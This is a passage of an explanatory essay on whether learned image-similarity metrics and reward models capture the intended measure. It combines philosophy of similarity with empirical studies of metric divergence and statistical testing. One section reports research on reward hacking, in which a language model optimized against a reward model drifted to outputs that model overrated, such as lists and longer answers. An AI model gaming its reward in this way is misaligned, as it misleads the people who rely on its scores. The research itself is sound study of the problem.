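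He also imagines three glasses. The first holds water, the second hydrochloric acid, and the third water coloured bright red with vegetable dye. The first two look most alike because both are colourless, but a thirsty person has good reason to group the first with the third. Even a single quality, such as pitch, can have more than one order. Middle C is closer in frequency to the D next to it than to the C an octave higher, yet many listeners would hesitate to call the D more similar.

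Naming the respect in which two things are similar removes the ambiguity, but Goodman thinks it also makes the word "similar" unnecessary, since saying that two discs are similar in being red just means that both are red. *Respects for Similarity* (Medin, Goldstone and Gentner, 1993) quotes his remark that "is similar to" works "as little more than a blank to be filled".

Judgments about pairs also don't always show which respect people had in mind. Goodman describes three discs. The first is half red and half blue, the second is half blue and half yellow, and the third is half yellow and half red. Each pair shares a colour, but no colour appears on all three. If people label two discs "similar" whenever they share a colour, these discs get the same labels as three plain red ones.

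Goodman doubts that laboratory measurements of similarity can settle such questions. Psychologists can build orderly maps of colours or tones from people's comparisons, but he sees no satisfactory way to check the maps against ordinary judgments, because nobody can specify the standard conditions for ordinary judgments. He thinks the experiments create a measure of similarity more than they reflect one. On this view, the quick judgments of small patches behind LPIPS set a standard for judgments made under those conditions, and whether to apply that standard to a family portrait is a separate question.

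### Going on in the same way

Saul Kripke, in *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), raises a doubt about what a person means, whereas grue raises doubts about what the evidence supports. Suppose someone has only ever added numbers below 57. Kripke defines "quus", an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and gives 5 otherwise. All the person's past sums fit both addition and quus. When the person now works out 68 + 57 and answers 125, a sceptic asks what makes 125, and not 5, the answer that fits what the person always meant by "plus".

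A developer who tells a judge to "go on judging similarity the same way" faces the same question. The judge's thousand past answers fit the ordinary standard of similarity, but they also fit other standards that would give a different answer on the next pair. The instruction to pick the closer image does not rule those out, because a sceptic can ask what the judge meant by "closer". Any further explanation would use words or examples that also fit more than one standard.

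The intended distance function could be the one that matches the judge's dispositions, meaning the answers the judge would give to new pairs. This suits a learned metric, whose purpose is to match human judgment. But dispositions include mistakes. A hurried judge may overlook a changed eye colour, and calling that answer a mistake requires a standard other than the judge's disposition to give it. People may also have no stable disposition when comparing two images that look like static.

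The solution Kripke finds in Wittgenstein relies on the community. Other people accept some of a judge's answers and correct others, and this practice makes it meaningful to call an answer right or wrong, even though nothing in the judge's mind fixes the standard. This works well for addition because people nearly always agree about sums. People agree much less about images, as the LPIPS judgments showed. When people split on a new triplet, the community gives little guidance about which answer to correct.

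### Innate standards and natural properties

W. V. Quine's essay "Natural Kinds" (1969) offers a less sceptical account. Quine argued that nobody could learn a word from examples without already finding some things more alike than others. The few examples of "yellow" that a child hears fit countless possible meanings, yet children learn the right one. He inferred that people are born with a sense of similarity, and that they share enough of it to understand each other. He also suggested that natural selection explains why this sense leads to good predictions, since creatures whose groupings led to bad ones tended to die before reproducing.

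If Quine is right, people can compare things without first naming a respect, because their biology already supplies one. One objection is that this selection all took place before $t$, so creatures who sensed similarity according to $d'$ would have survived equally well. That is a serious problem for anyone who wants to use evolution to prove that future emeralds will be green. It is less serious for a metric of how things look to people, which has to match the human sense of similarity whether or not that sense is a good guide to nature. Developers can study that sense by experiment, like any other biological trait.

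But people also depart from their innate sense of similarity. Quine stressed that science regroups things, as when it classes whales with mammals rather than fish. An innate standard is also unlikely to determine whether a restorer does worse by changing a digit on a number plate or a leaf on a tree, because that depends on why someone wants the photograph.

David Lewis looked for the answer in the world rather than in human biology. In "New Work for a Theory of Universals" (1983), he held that a small minority of properties are natural, meaning that things that share them really resemble each other. The others, including grue and almost all of Goodman's classes, are arbitrary collections. On this view, Goodman's count fails because it gives arbitrary properties the same weight as natural ones. Lewis also used naturalness to answer Kripke's sceptic. He held that when several meanings fit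 how people use a word, it has the most natural one, so "plus" means addition rather than quus, even though nothing in the speaker's head settles which is meant.

For distance functions, this means the intended one would be the most natural of those that fit the checked pairs, a test that does not depend on anyone's vocabulary. Lewis's proposal counts strongly against $d'$ and against a network with an extra bump at one unchecked image. It helps much less in choosing between sensible candidates. His clearest examples of natural properties come from physics, such as mass and charge, and physical differences are a poor guide to the differences people care about, as the spilled bucket and the leaked password showed. For musical notes, nearness in frequency and sameness up to octaves both look natural, so naturalness does not settle whether middle C is closer to the D or to the higher C. Developers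 would also need a way to measure naturalness. The nearest thing they have is simplicity, and whether training networks favours simple functions is an empirical question.

### Respects that come from the comparison

Medin and colleagues accept that similarity is flexible but argue that it is not arbitrary, because context and the act of comparison determine in orderly ways which respects count. In one experiment they describe, people judged a snake and a raccoon to be much more similar when the experimenter mentioned pets than when the experimenter gave no context. In another, an experimenter showed young children an object and asked for "another one" or for "another wug". Children who heard the unfamiliar noun relied more on shape and less on size or texture. The respects that count also depend on age and training. A five-year-old typically says that a cloud is like a sponge because both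 are round and fluffy, while an adult says that both hold water and give it back.

They also think Goodman overlooks how people combine several properties into one judgment. Some studies of categorization found that people multiply the effects of matches and mismatches instead of adding them. This corresponds to similarity falling exponentially with distance, $s = e^{-d}$. If a difference in shape contributes 1 to the distance and a difference in colour contributes 2, the similarity is about 0.37 when only shape differs, 0.14 when only colour differs and $e^{-3} \approx 0.05$ when both differ, which is the product of the other two. A list of respects does not include this rule, so the concept of similarity still adds information after someone has named them all.

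The comparison also determines which parts people match. Medin and colleagues imagine one person in a black and white striped shirt with red and green checked trousers, and another in a black and white checked shirt with red and green striped trousers. If an observer matches shirt with shirt, the colours agree and the patterns differ, while matching stripes with stripes does the reverse. The number of matching features is therefore undefined until someone decides which parts correspond.

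On this account, a distance function of two items leaves out a third argument, the context. The full function is $d(x,y;c)$, where the context $c$ includes the purpose of the comparison. Goodman concedes much of this, since he says that similarity is perfectly definite relative to a context. This helps developers, who usually know what their program is for. A program that restores family photographs and one that makes number plates readable can have different intended metrics, each definite enough to use. But a context has to be specific to settle hard pairs. The purpose "restoring family photographs" does not determine whether losing a smile is worse than losing a scar.

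### Asymmetry and context in people's judgments

Tversky's *Features of Similarity* (1977) provides the best-known evidence that people's similarity judgments do not behave like distances. Tversky gave Israeli college students 21 pairs of countries in which one country was more prominent than the other, such as China and North Korea. Of 69 students who chose between two phrasings, 66 preferred to say that North Korea is similar to China rather than the reverse. Two other groups of 77 students each rated the same pairs on a 20-point scale, with the countries in opposite orders. On average, the ratings were significantly higher when students judged how similar the less prominent country was to the more prominent one.

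Phrasing alone does not explain the effect. In another experiment, 32 people saw two block letters in quick succession and said whether they were the same. They knew in advance which letter was the standard. When one letter contained the other, as E contains F, people mistook the smaller letter for a larger standard 17.1% of the time, and the larger letter for a smaller standard 12.4% of the time.

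Tversky explained such results by treating each item as a set of features. If $A$ and $B$ are the features of $a$ and $b$, the similarity of $a$ to $b$ is

$$S(a,b) = \theta f(A \cap B) - \alpha f(A \setminus B) - \beta f(B \setminus A),$$

where $f$ measures how prominent a set of features is, and $\theta$, $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are weights. People focus on the item they are asked about, which makes $\alpha$ larger than $\beta$. Suppose $f$ just counts features, $\theta = \alpha = 1$ and $\beta = \tfrac12$. If $a$ and $b$ share 10 features, $a$ has 2 others and $b$ has 6 others, then $S(a,b) = 10-2-3 = 5$ but $S(b,a) = 10-6-1 = 3$.

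The wording of the question can reverse which of two pairs people judge to be more similar. Tversky asked 30 students which pair of countries was more similar, and 67% chose West and East Germany over Ceylon and Nepal. He asked another 30 which pair was more different, and 70% again chose the two Germanies. The students knew more about the Germanies, so they could think of more features the two countries shared and more that set them apart. No distance function can match both majorities, because it gives each pair only one number.

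Tversky also found that similarity judgments depend on the other options offered. When one group chose the country most similar to Austria from Sweden, Poland and Hungary, 49% chose Sweden, 36% Hungary and 15% Poland. When another group had Norway in place of Poland, 14% chose Sweden, 60% Hungary and 26% Norway. Tversky argued that people grouped the countries by political system, which Austria shared with Sweden, when the set included Poland, and by geography when it included Norway.

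This result is weaker than it looks. Evers and Lakens (2014), in *Revisiting Tversky's diagnosticity principle*, examine the simpler explanation that Norway takes votes from Sweden and Poland takes votes from Hungary. If everyone who chose Norway would otherwise have chosen Sweden, and everyone who chose Poland would otherwise have chosen Hungary, then Sweden's support was 49% in one group and 40% in the other, a shift of 9 percentage points instead of 35.

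Evers and Lakens ran four preregistered studies, two with countries and two with drawings of faces, each with about 200 to 250 people in the similarity task. They reproduced a smaller version of Tversky's effect when people chose one option. They then asked people to rank all the options, so that an extra country could not take votes from another. The average effect fell to 0.09 standard deviations, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.07 to 0.25. One of the studies with faces still showed a shift of 17.5 points, which Evers and Lakens could not explain. The studies tested only the effect of the set of options, not asymmetry or the effect of an explicit context such as pets.

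Asymmetry is manageable in image restoration because one image is always the original and the other the restoration, so developers can drop the symmetry axiom and learn the difference in that direction only. A failure of the triangle inequality would be a more serious problem. Tversky adapts an example from William James in which Jamaica is similar to Cuba because they are close together, Cuba is similar to Russia because of their politics, and Jamaica and Russia are not similar at all. Suppose the three distances, in that order, are 1, 9 and 10 for geography, and 9, 1 and 10 for politics. Each set of distances satisfies the inequality. But if people judge each pair by whichever respect makes it closest, the distances are 1, 1 and 10, which violate the inequality because 10 is more than 1 + 1. If the intended distance function works this way, developers can't use the triangle inequality to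 infer limits on unchecked pairs from checked ones.

### Whether there is one intended metric

These arguments show neither that all questions about similarity have answers nor that none do. What it means to validate a metric depends on what determines its target.

Sometimes there is a definite target that people cannot state. For example, it is a fact about human vision whether viewers can tell a restoration from its original on a given screen at a given distance, though no viewer could write down the rule. Validation is then measurement, because each check has a right answer and a mismatch counts against the metric. Developers can reduce human error by asking more people. If five judges each have an independent 60% chance of being right, the majority is right about 68% of the time, and with 101 judges this rises to about 98%. The observed pairs still underdetermine the metric, but only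 because developers do not know which candidate matches the target.

For other questions, people have to think further before there is an answer for the metric to match. Suppose a restorer removes a scar from an old portrait. Judges may first call the result close to the original because the skin looks natural, then change their minds when someone points out that the family remembers the scar. Similarly, experts choosing a metric for fair treatment may have to work out which differences between people should count. Goodman described the justification of logical rules as mutual adjustment, in which people give up a rule if it leads to an inference they refuse to accept, and reject an inference if it breaks a rule they refuse to change. People can adjust a metric and its labels to each other in the same way.

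A quick first answer is therefore weak evidence about the target. To validate the metric, developers would have to show judges the relevant considerations, let them revise their answers, and compare the metric with the answers they settle on. They would also have to vary the order of the arguments. If people mind the missing scar after hearing the arguments in one order but not in another, reflection has not produced a single target. Judges who are shown the metric's outputs may also come to agree with them only through familiarity.

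There may also be no fact about which distance function is the intended one. One restoration might shift every colour slightly while another loses some faint texture in the sky, and people who know the purpose may, even after reflection, find nothing that makes either one closer to the original. Developers then cannot test whether the metric gives the right answer. They can adopt a convention, state that it is one, and test whether the metric follows it. Or they can keep all the acceptable functions and rely only on what these have in common. If the acceptable functions give distances ranging from 2 to 8 between a restoration and its original, the claim that the distance is below 9 is correct, but the claim that it is below 5 is neither correct nor incorrect.

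A single metric may have to cover pairs of all these kinds, and counting votes can't tell them apart. If 60% of people prefer one restoration, a majority of a 101-person panel will prefer it about 98% of the time, whether people are detecting a fact imperfectly or have different tastes. Changing the conditions of judgment is more informative. If there is a fact that hurried judges miss, more time and a larger image should raise agreement. If the question needs reflection, answers should shift when people hear new reasons and then settle. A split that remains after these tests suggests that the pair has no single right answer, but doesn't prove it, since a reason nobody has thought of yet might still produce agreement.

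## How equally accurate metrics diverge on novel and optimized inputs

The bumps and the unchecked colour direction are artificial examples, built to show that two metrics can agree on every checked pair and differ elsewhere. Metrics that researchers built for practical use also diverge.

*Comparison of Full-Reference Image Quality Models for Optimization of Image Processing Systems* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) tested image metrics against several databases of human ratings. One of these, LIVE, contains 779 copies of 29 photographs, damaged in familiar ways such as noise, blur and JPEG compression. Others contain the output of programs that remove noise, enlarge small images or generate textures. The table gives the rank correlation between each metric's scores and human ratings, which is 1 if both rank the images identically and near 0 if the rankings are unrelated.

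| Metric | LIVE | Noise removal | Enlargement | Texture generation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MS-SSIM | 0.932 | 0.246 | 0.717 | 0.469 |
| GMSD | 0.948 | 0.389 | 0.765 | 0.006 |
| VSI | 0.956 | 0.528 | 0.584 | 0.123 |
| LPIPS | 0.932 | 0.457 | 0.669 | 0.663 |
| DISTS | 0.954 | 0.636 | 0.809 | 0.923 |

MS-SSIM applies SSIM at several resolutions, GMSD compares the strength of local edges, and VSI gives extra weight to regions that draw the eye. All three are hand-designed formulas. DISTS, like LPIPS, is a learned metric that compares features from the VGG classifier. On LIVE the five correlations lie within 0.024 of each other, so LIVE alone gives a developer little reason to prefer one metric to another. On generated textures the correlations range from 0.006 to 0.923.

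Textures are hard for a metric that compares images point by point, because two photographs of the same lawn look alike even though no blade of grass is in the same place. *Image Quality Assessment* (Ding, Ma and colleagues, 2020) compares two altered versions of a picture of grass, one damaged by JPEG compression and the other a fresh sample of the same grass. People rate the fresh sample higher, but LPIPS and seven other metrics rank the compressed version higher. The paper introduced DISTS, whose training included pairs of patches cut from the same texture. Textures were therefore not a novel input for DISTS, and its result of 0.923 partly reflects that training.

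### Metrics trained for one kind of similarity

*Towards Unified Benchmark and Models for Multi-Modal Perceptual Metrics* (Ghazanfari, Garg and colleagues, 2024) introduces UniSim-Bench, a benchmark of 25 datasets covering seven kinds of similarity judgment. The paper compares specialized metrics with the general models they were built from. Most of these general models are versions of CLIP, a network trained on captioned images to turn pictures and texts into vectors in one shared space, where the angle between two vectors measures similarity.

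DreamSim, for example, is a CLIP model trained further on forced choices between synthetic images that differ in features such as pose, viewpoint and the number of objects. This training raised agreement with people from 85.1% to 95.3% on that dataset, and from 68.6% to 73.3% on the image patches used to develop LPIPS. But accuracy at finding the odd one out among three images fell from 71.3% to 61.4%, and the score for finding the closest matches to a picture in a large collection fell from 43.8 to 38.0.

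Three of the seven tasks were new to all the specialized metrics: comparing attributes such as brightness, finding the odd one out, and retrieving matching images. The averages over these three tasks were as follows.

| Metric | What its training covered | General model | Specialized metric |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamSim | similarity of two images | 61.9 | 56.6 |
| HPSv2 | fit of a generated image to a prompt | 62.9 | 53.6 |
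| LIQE | image quality | 61.9 | 49.9 |
| PAC-S | fit of a caption to an image | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| ImageReward | fit of a generated image to a prompt | 55.1 | 59.0 |

Three of the five metrics lost accuracy on the new tasks and two gained, so specialization does not always harm performance elsewhere. Training on several tasks at once did not prevent the loss. Ghazanfari and colleagues trained their own models on four of the seven tasks, and their larger CLIP-based model improved from 76.8% to 85.3% on those four but fell from 59.4% to 48.8% on the other three.

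Most of these comparisons are between a metric and a less accurate one, but one pair is nearly equal in accuracy. LIQE scored 74.4% at choosing the more similar of two images, and one of the general CLIP models scored 73.9%. At retrieval, LIQE scored 18.8 and the CLIP model 45.5. Part of this gap may come from how the researchers ran the test. LIQE in its normal form cannot do retrieval, so they used only its image and text encoders.

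More varied training data helped when the new inputs were of a related kind. The larger model averaged 65.8% on two unseen datasets for matching images to prompts when its training data for that task came from one dataset, and 70.9% when it came from two. Adding a third, much smaller dataset made no further difference.

### Two models that predict temperature

A fall in accuracy shows that a metric is wrong about some new inputs. In *What Do Learned Models Measure?*, Žliobaitė (2026) argues that people who treat a model's output as a measurement should also check whether equally legitimate versions of the model agree. Such versions might come from retraining the model on new data or with different sensors. Žliobaitė calls a measurement stable if all of them give the same reading for the same observation, apart from permitted changes of scale. A robustness test instead disturbs the inputs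 to a single model.

In Žliobaitė's example, two linear models estimate temperature from air-quality records. Each uses relative humidity, absolute humidity and two gas sensors, but the gas sensors differ between the models. Žliobaitė trained both models on the first 60% of the records and tested them on the last 20%, leaving a gap so that conditions would change. The models had similar errors and about equally reliable uncertainty estimates, and adding noise to the inputs harmed both to a similar degree. But the difference between their temperature estimates varied systematically with the true temperature.

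The two humidity readings nearly determine the temperature through a physical formula. The formula is not linear, so each linear model relies on its own gas sensors to correct the remaining error. A class of functions that included the formula would leave less room for the models to disagree.

In this small demonstration, Žliobaitė chose the sensors to produce the effect and shows the disagreement only in a graph, without stating its typical size. The size matters because accuracy limits disagreement. Two models that are each within 1 degree of the truth can differ by at most 2 degrees, but two that are each off by 5 degrees can differ by 10. Equal accuracy therefore guarantees close agreement only if the accuracy is high, and only on the kinds of input where someone measured it.

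Žliobaitė argues that when two legitimate versions disagree, nobody can justifiably call only one of them valid. That seems too strong for temperature, since an ordinary thermometer can show which model is closer. It applies better to a learned metric on unchecked pairs, where developers have no such instrument.

### Twenty-five reward models

The largest experiment on equally accurate models concerns reward models, which developers use to train chatbots. A reward model takes a prompt and a response and scores how good the response is. Unlike a distance, this score doesn't compare the response with an original, can be negative, and isn't subject to the triangle inequality. But developers usually train a reward model on forced choices, with the Bradley-Terry model, and then adjust a chatbot to raise its score, much as they adjust a restorer to lower a distance.

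Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, pretrained five language models from scratch at each of three sizes, from 220 million to 3 billion parameters. The five models at each size differed only in their random seed, which set the initial weights and the sample of pretraining text. For each of three tasks, the researchers then turned each language model into a reward model five times, again with different seeds. This gave 25 reward models for each size and task. The tasks were summarizing online posts, answering helpfully, and keeping summaries true to their source.

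The 25 models were almost equally accurate on held-out data of the same kind as the training data. The largest models averaged 71.4% on summaries, 69.2% on helpfulness and 91.3% on factual consistency. Across all sizes and tasks, the standard deviation of accuracy within a group of 25 was at most 1.2 percentage points.

The researchers then had another language model write several responses to each prompt and recorded which one each reward model scored highest. With 16 responses, two reward models from different pretraining runs ranked the same response first only 39% to 45% of the time, depending on model size and task. Two from the same pretraining run agreed 55% to 70% of the time. Two random choices would match about 6% of the time. These figures cover summaries and helpfulness, and the larger models did not agree consistently more often than the smaller ones.

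Disagreement about which response is best may be harmless if the top responses are almost equally good. For the largest models on summaries, the average score rose from 0.67 for a single response to 2.88 for the best of 64, according to the reward model that made the selection. Reward models from other pretraining runs gave the selected summaries an average of 2.35. Selection therefore improved the summaries according to these models too, but by only about three quarters as much as the selecting model's scores indicated. The proportion was about the same when the choice was between only two summaries.

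All 25 models in a group learned from the same human labels, but much of their disagreement came from pretraining, before they had seen any labels. In metric terms, the scores depended on the feature map as well as the checked pairs. Models that share a feature map can still disagree. *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment* (2025) describes ten reward models that share one frozen language model, with only the final part trained separately. They gave substantially different scores to the same responses. The gap between the scores of the preferred and rejected responses also varied across models, so constant offsets cannot explain the result, although differences of scale might explain some of it.

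Changes to the input can reduce a metric's accuracy even when nobody chose them for their effect on the score. The survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025) describes a reward model whose accuracy fell from 72.3% to 65.69% when researchers replaced some words in the responses with random ones. Translating the prompts into other languages lowered accuracy less, to 70.29%.

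Eisenstein and colleagues found larger failures when they trained a language model to raise the reward than when they used the reward to pick among finished responses. They used a penalty to keep the language model close to its original behaviour and scored the results with a larger reward model. With the smallest reward models on the helpfulness task, weakening the penalty from 0.1 to 0.025 lowered the larger model's average score from 1.43 to −0.35. The language model had moved to responses that the reward model used in training scored highly and the larger one scored badly. On the summarization task, the reward models' rankings of the responses also diverged as training went on, especially between reward models from different pretraining runs.

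In other cases the reward models agreed and were probably all wrong. On the helpfulness task, about half of the responses were lists after training with any of three of the five reward models examined, or with the average of all five. Only about 8% of responses in the human data were lists, and lists were no more common among preferred responses than among rejected ones. Summaries doubled in length after training with the averaged reward, although people had preferred only slightly longer ones. Averaging helped with errors that only some of the models made, but it did not prevent these failures, because the models rewarded the same features.

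### How an optimizer reaches distance zero

Optimizing an image against a metric can go wrong when the metric ignores some of the ways images differ. The earlier distance ignores the second coordinate, so it puts (3, 1) and (3, 7) at zero. If (3, 1) is the original image and a program starts at (0, 7) and follows the gradient to reduce the distance, it changes only the first coordinate and stops at (3, 7). The distance is now zero, but the second coordinate is as wrong as it was at the start. If the program had started at (0, 1.5), it would have stopped at (3, 1.5), which is much closer to the original but also has a distance of zero.

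GMSD, one of the metrics in the first table, gives some pairs of different photographs a distance of zero. It compares how sharply brightness changes from one pixel to the next in each image. Darkening every pixel by the same amount doesn't alter these changes, so the distance between the original and the darkened copy is zero. GMSD also summarizes the local differences between two images by their standard deviation. Ding and colleagues point out that this is zero whenever the differences are equal everywhere, however large they are.

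A collision can be desirable. Ding and colleagues started from a random image and adjusted it until 1,475 averages, one for each colour channel and one for each feature channel of VGG, matched those of a texture photograph. The result looked like another sample of the same texture, which is a good reason to discard the rest of the information when comparing images of a lawn. But averages over a whole image contain little information about where anything is, so a metric that used only these averages would be a poor guide for restoring a face.

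Tests on ordinary damaged photographs rarely reveal pairs of images that look different but that the metric places almost no distance apart. Blur and compression usually change features the metric measures as well as features it doesn't, so the distance rises with the damage. An optimizer that minimizes the distance is only driven to remove the differences the metric measures, so the others can remain.

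### Recovering a photograph under 17 metrics

Ding and colleagues tested for this problem directly. They took a known photograph $x$ and searched for

$$y^* = \arg\min_y D(x,y),$$

where $D$ is the metric under test. The search started from another image and changed its pixels step by step to reduce the distance. The right answer is $x$ itself, and with squared pixel error for $D$ the search has no other solution. They ran the search with 17 metrics, five of which used deep networks, and from two starting images, one of random noise and one a heavily compressed copy of the photograph.

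With every metric, the final image had a much smaller distance from the photograph than the starting image did. But only the searches with MS-SSIM, DISTS, PAMSE and NLPD recovered the photograph, and many of the others ended with an image that looked worse than the starting image. The result with LPIPS was in between. In the version of the test that Ding and colleagues reported alongside DISTS, the search with LPIPS recovered most of the photograph from noise but left visible artefacts, while the search with GMSD failed badly.

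The researchers attribute the failures to feature maps that send different images to the same features. The four metrics that succeeded use maps that send different images to different features. This explanation also fits the effect of the starting image. Searches with the failing metrics generally recovered more when they started from the compressed copy, which already had roughly the right brightness, just as (0, 1.5) was a better start than (0, 7).

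A search might also fail because it gets stuck at an image that no small change improves, even though a better one exists further away. The 2020 results don't rule out either explanation. *HoOPOE* (2026) tests whether getting stuck is the problem for holographic displays, where a grainy pattern called speckle spoils the image. With an existing perceptual metric, searches from different starting points got stuck in different places, but the distances there were similarly low. Getting stuck was therefore not the main reason the metric worked poorly as a training target.

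DISTS avoids collisions by including the pixel values themselves among its features, so no two different images have the same features. This rules out a distance of exactly zero between different images, but not a very small one. If the second coordinate in the example has a weight of 0.0001 instead of 0, (3, 7) is at distance 0.06 from (3, 1). A search that stops at any distance below 0.1 could still end at (3, 7).

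### Training 44 networks with 11 metrics

A restoration network has a harder task than this search because it never sees the original when in use. Ding and colleagues chose ten of the 17 metrics and added pixel error, the mean absolute difference between pixel values. They trained four networks with each of the eleven metrics: one to remove noise, one to remove blur, one to enlarge images by a factor of four, and one to compress them to at most 0.25 bits per pixel. They trained all 44 networks on 4,744 photographs, first with pixel error and then with each network's own metric, so any later gain over pixel error would be due to the second stage.

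The researchers checked that the training had worked by scoring the networks' output on new photographs with all eleven metrics. In 43 of the 44 cases, the network trained on a metric got the best average score on that metric. Within each task, a different network therefore came first on nearly every metric, although all the metrics scored the same images. At most one of these networks per task could also be first in the human ranking.

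The human ranking came from 25 people who compared the results in pairs, with the original shown between them, and chose the higher-quality one. They could zoom in and had no time limit. The 20 test photographs, four tasks and 55 possible pairs of metrics gave 4,400 comparisons, each judged by at least five people. A Bradley-Terry model converted the choices into a ranking.

MS-SSIM had no statistically significant advantage over plain pixel error on any of the four tasks, though the researchers report that it is far better at explaining existing databases of human ratings. As a rough indication of the gap, MS-SSIM had rank correlations with human ratings of 0.795 and 0.717 on two databases of enlarged images, while PSNR, a score computed from squared pixel error, had 0.592 and 0.360. With only 20 photographs, the test could have missed a small advantage in training, but it should have revealed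 a large and consistent one.

Several other metrics did worse than pixel error as training targets. On the TID2013 rating database, VSI agreed with human scores better than LPIPS did, with a rank correlation of 0.889 compared with 0.670. But when the two metrics were used to train networks for deblurring, enlargement and compression, people preferred the output of the networks trained with LPIPS. The networks trained with VSI often drew false ripples beside edges.

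Other metrics also caused characteristic damage. Networks trained with GMSD produced ripples too, and their denoised images were too dark, as expected from a metric that ignores overall brightness. MAD, which compares simple statistics of filtered images, led to white dots. VIF, which is designed to allow for restorations that look better than the original, led to exaggerated contrast. The networks produced these artifacts just by learning to lower the number they were trained on, without anyone trying to fool the metrics.

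Collisions do not explain every failure. Pixel error has none, but networks trained with it produced blurred images. Suppose that, given the damaged photograph, a pixel is equally likely to have been black (0) or white (1). Guessing either one gives an expected squared error of 0.5, while guessing grey (0.5) gives 0.25. Training on squared error therefore favours grey, and over many pixels the result is a blur, even though a sharp guess might look more like a photograph. Training on absolute error had a similar effect in the experiments. Avoiding extreme guesses is useful for removing noise, and pixel error and MS-SSIM gave the best results of the eleven metrics on that task.

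On the other three tasks, LPIPS and DISTS did best. They also remained more accurate as judges of the new images, with rank correlations between 0.78 and 0.89 with the human ranking of the eleven networks on those tasks, while none of the other nine metrics exceeded 0.60 on any task. On noise removal, LPIPS reached 0.71 but DISTS only 0.35, and networks trained with either sometimes left noise in smooth areas as if it were texture. The researchers had designed DISTS, but LPIPS came from another group and did about as well except on enlargement, where DISTS was significantly better.

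These results show that ratings of ordinary damaged images are a weak guide to how a metric will behave as a training target. Learned metrics can still be useful for that purpose, since the two best metrics on most tasks were learned. The artefacts also depend on the network and the training method, so training a different restorer might expose different weaknesses.

### Later results on metrics as training targets

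*The Unanticipated Asymmetry Between Perceptual Optimization and Assessment* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) returned to the question with a newer enlargement network. It compared six metrics that used the DISTS formula with different feature maps, and found that accuracy on rating databases hardly predicted how well a metric worked as a training target. One of the six, built on a VGG network with random weights, came last on every rating database. But when it was the only training target in the second stage, the results had an average quality score of 58.0, compared with 54.4 for a metric built on a trained ResNet-50 classifier and 42.0 for one built on CLIP. Training on pixel error alone gave 52.0.

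The choice of metric mattered less when the researchers added an adversarial loss, a second training signal from a network that learns to tell restored images from real photographs. The five metrics with trained feature maps then led to average scores between 61.6 and 62.1, and the one with random weights did worse, at 55.7. Some of the divergence in the earlier experiments may therefore disappear when the metric is only one part of the training target, as it often is in practice.

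The quality scores in this study came from four learned models that judge an image without seeing the original, not from people, and their scores also diverged. When Zhang, Wang and colleagues trained on the CLIP-based metric together with pixel error, the resulting images scored 38.7 on MANIQA, its lowest score for any of the six metrics, but 66.1 on LIQE, its highest. LIQE is also built on CLIP, so it may share weaknesses with the metric used in training, as reward models from the same pretraining run can.

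More favourable reports have the same difficulty. *MILO* (2025) presents a newer learned metric and finds that models trained on it remove noise significantly better than models trained on pixel error. The evidence for noise removal is scores from SSIM, LPIPS and a metric by the same researchers, which show that the gain is not confined to the metric used in training, but not that people would see it. *Evaluation of Visual Processing Should Be Human-Centered, Not Metric-Centered* (2026) argues that the output of generative restorers, which now invent plausible fine detail, has systematically weakened the match between quality metrics and human perception.

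## What testing on random pairs can rule out

A single clear failure refutes the claim that a learned metric always matches the intended one, however many other pairs the metric gets right. For example, the metric might assign almost zero distance between an original image and a restoration that has lost a face. A pass rules out only the candidate functions that would have failed on that pair. It leaves all the others, including those that are wrong only around some image nobody has checked.

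Developers can often use a metric that is occasionally wrong if they know how often. Let $p$ be the failure rate, the fraction of pairs from some source on which the metric contradicts a clear human verdict, for example by putting a restoration close to its original when people agree it is far. A metric that fails on 1 pair in 1,000 will pass 100 random tests about 90% of the time, but 3,000 only about 5% of the time. A long run without failures is evidence that failures are rare, but it doesn't show which pairs the metric still fails on.

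### The rule of three

If developers draw $N$ pairs independently, a metric with failure rate $p$ passes every test with probability $(1-p)^N$. To find the rate at which a clean run becomes a 1-in-20 event, set this probability to 0.05 and take logarithms. For small $p$, $\ln(1-p) \approx -p$, so

$$(1-p)^N = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{N} \approx \frac{3}{N}.$$

If a learned metric passes all $N$ tests on random pairs, the rule of three says with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below about $3/N$, because any higher rate would produce $N$ straight passes less than 5% of the time. The limit is 1% after 300 passes and 1 in 10,000 after 30,000. The approximation is already close at 30 passes, where it gives 10% and the exact limit is 9.5%. A single failure among the $N$ tests raises the limit to about $4.7/N$.

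The rule is common in medicine. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who report a series of operations without complications. A surgeon with 100 such operations can rule out a complication rate above about 3%, but not a rate of 2%.

The 95% is how often the method gives a true limit over many uses. The probability that one particular metric has a failure rate below $3/N$ also depends on what was known before the tests. *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent for X-rays that caused no serious reactions in 167 patients. The rule of three puts the risk below 1.8%. But the old agent caused reactions in only 0.15% of patients. Someone who expected a similar risk from the new one, and was 95% sure before seeing the results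 that it was below 0.75%, could be 95% sure afterward that it was below 0.11%.

It is hard to choose a starting assumption that favors no particular failure rate. If every failure rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely beforehand, the limit is about $3/(N+1)$, almost the same as the rule of three. Winkler and colleagues show that other assumptions that statisticians regard as neutral give much lower limits. Developers who have tested several earlier metrics on the same kind of photograph might justify expecting a low failure rate, but they have no such record for a kind of input that nobody has tested.

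### What the rule assumes

The limit on the failure rate assumes that the tests are independent. Suppose developers cut 30,000 pairs of patches from 100 photographs, and the metric tends to fail on all the patches from a photograph or on none. A run with no failures then gives little more evidence than 100 independent tests would, so the upper limit on the failure rate is closer to 3% than to 1 in 10,000.

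Developers also have to choose the metric before they see the results. If they try $M$ metrics on the same pairs and keep one that passes every test, each bad metric had a chance of passing. The chance that at least one metric with a failure rate of $p$ or higher passes is at most $M(1-p)^N$, and setting this to 0.05 gives a limit on $p$ of about $\ln(20M)/N$. With 1,000 metrics and 30,000 pairs, the limit rises from 1 in 10,000 to about 1 in 3,000. If the test pairs were already used in training, this correction may not apply, because a network with enough extra units can fit them all regardless of how it behaves on other pairs. For the same reason, developers who retrain a metric after a failure need fresh pairs to test it again.

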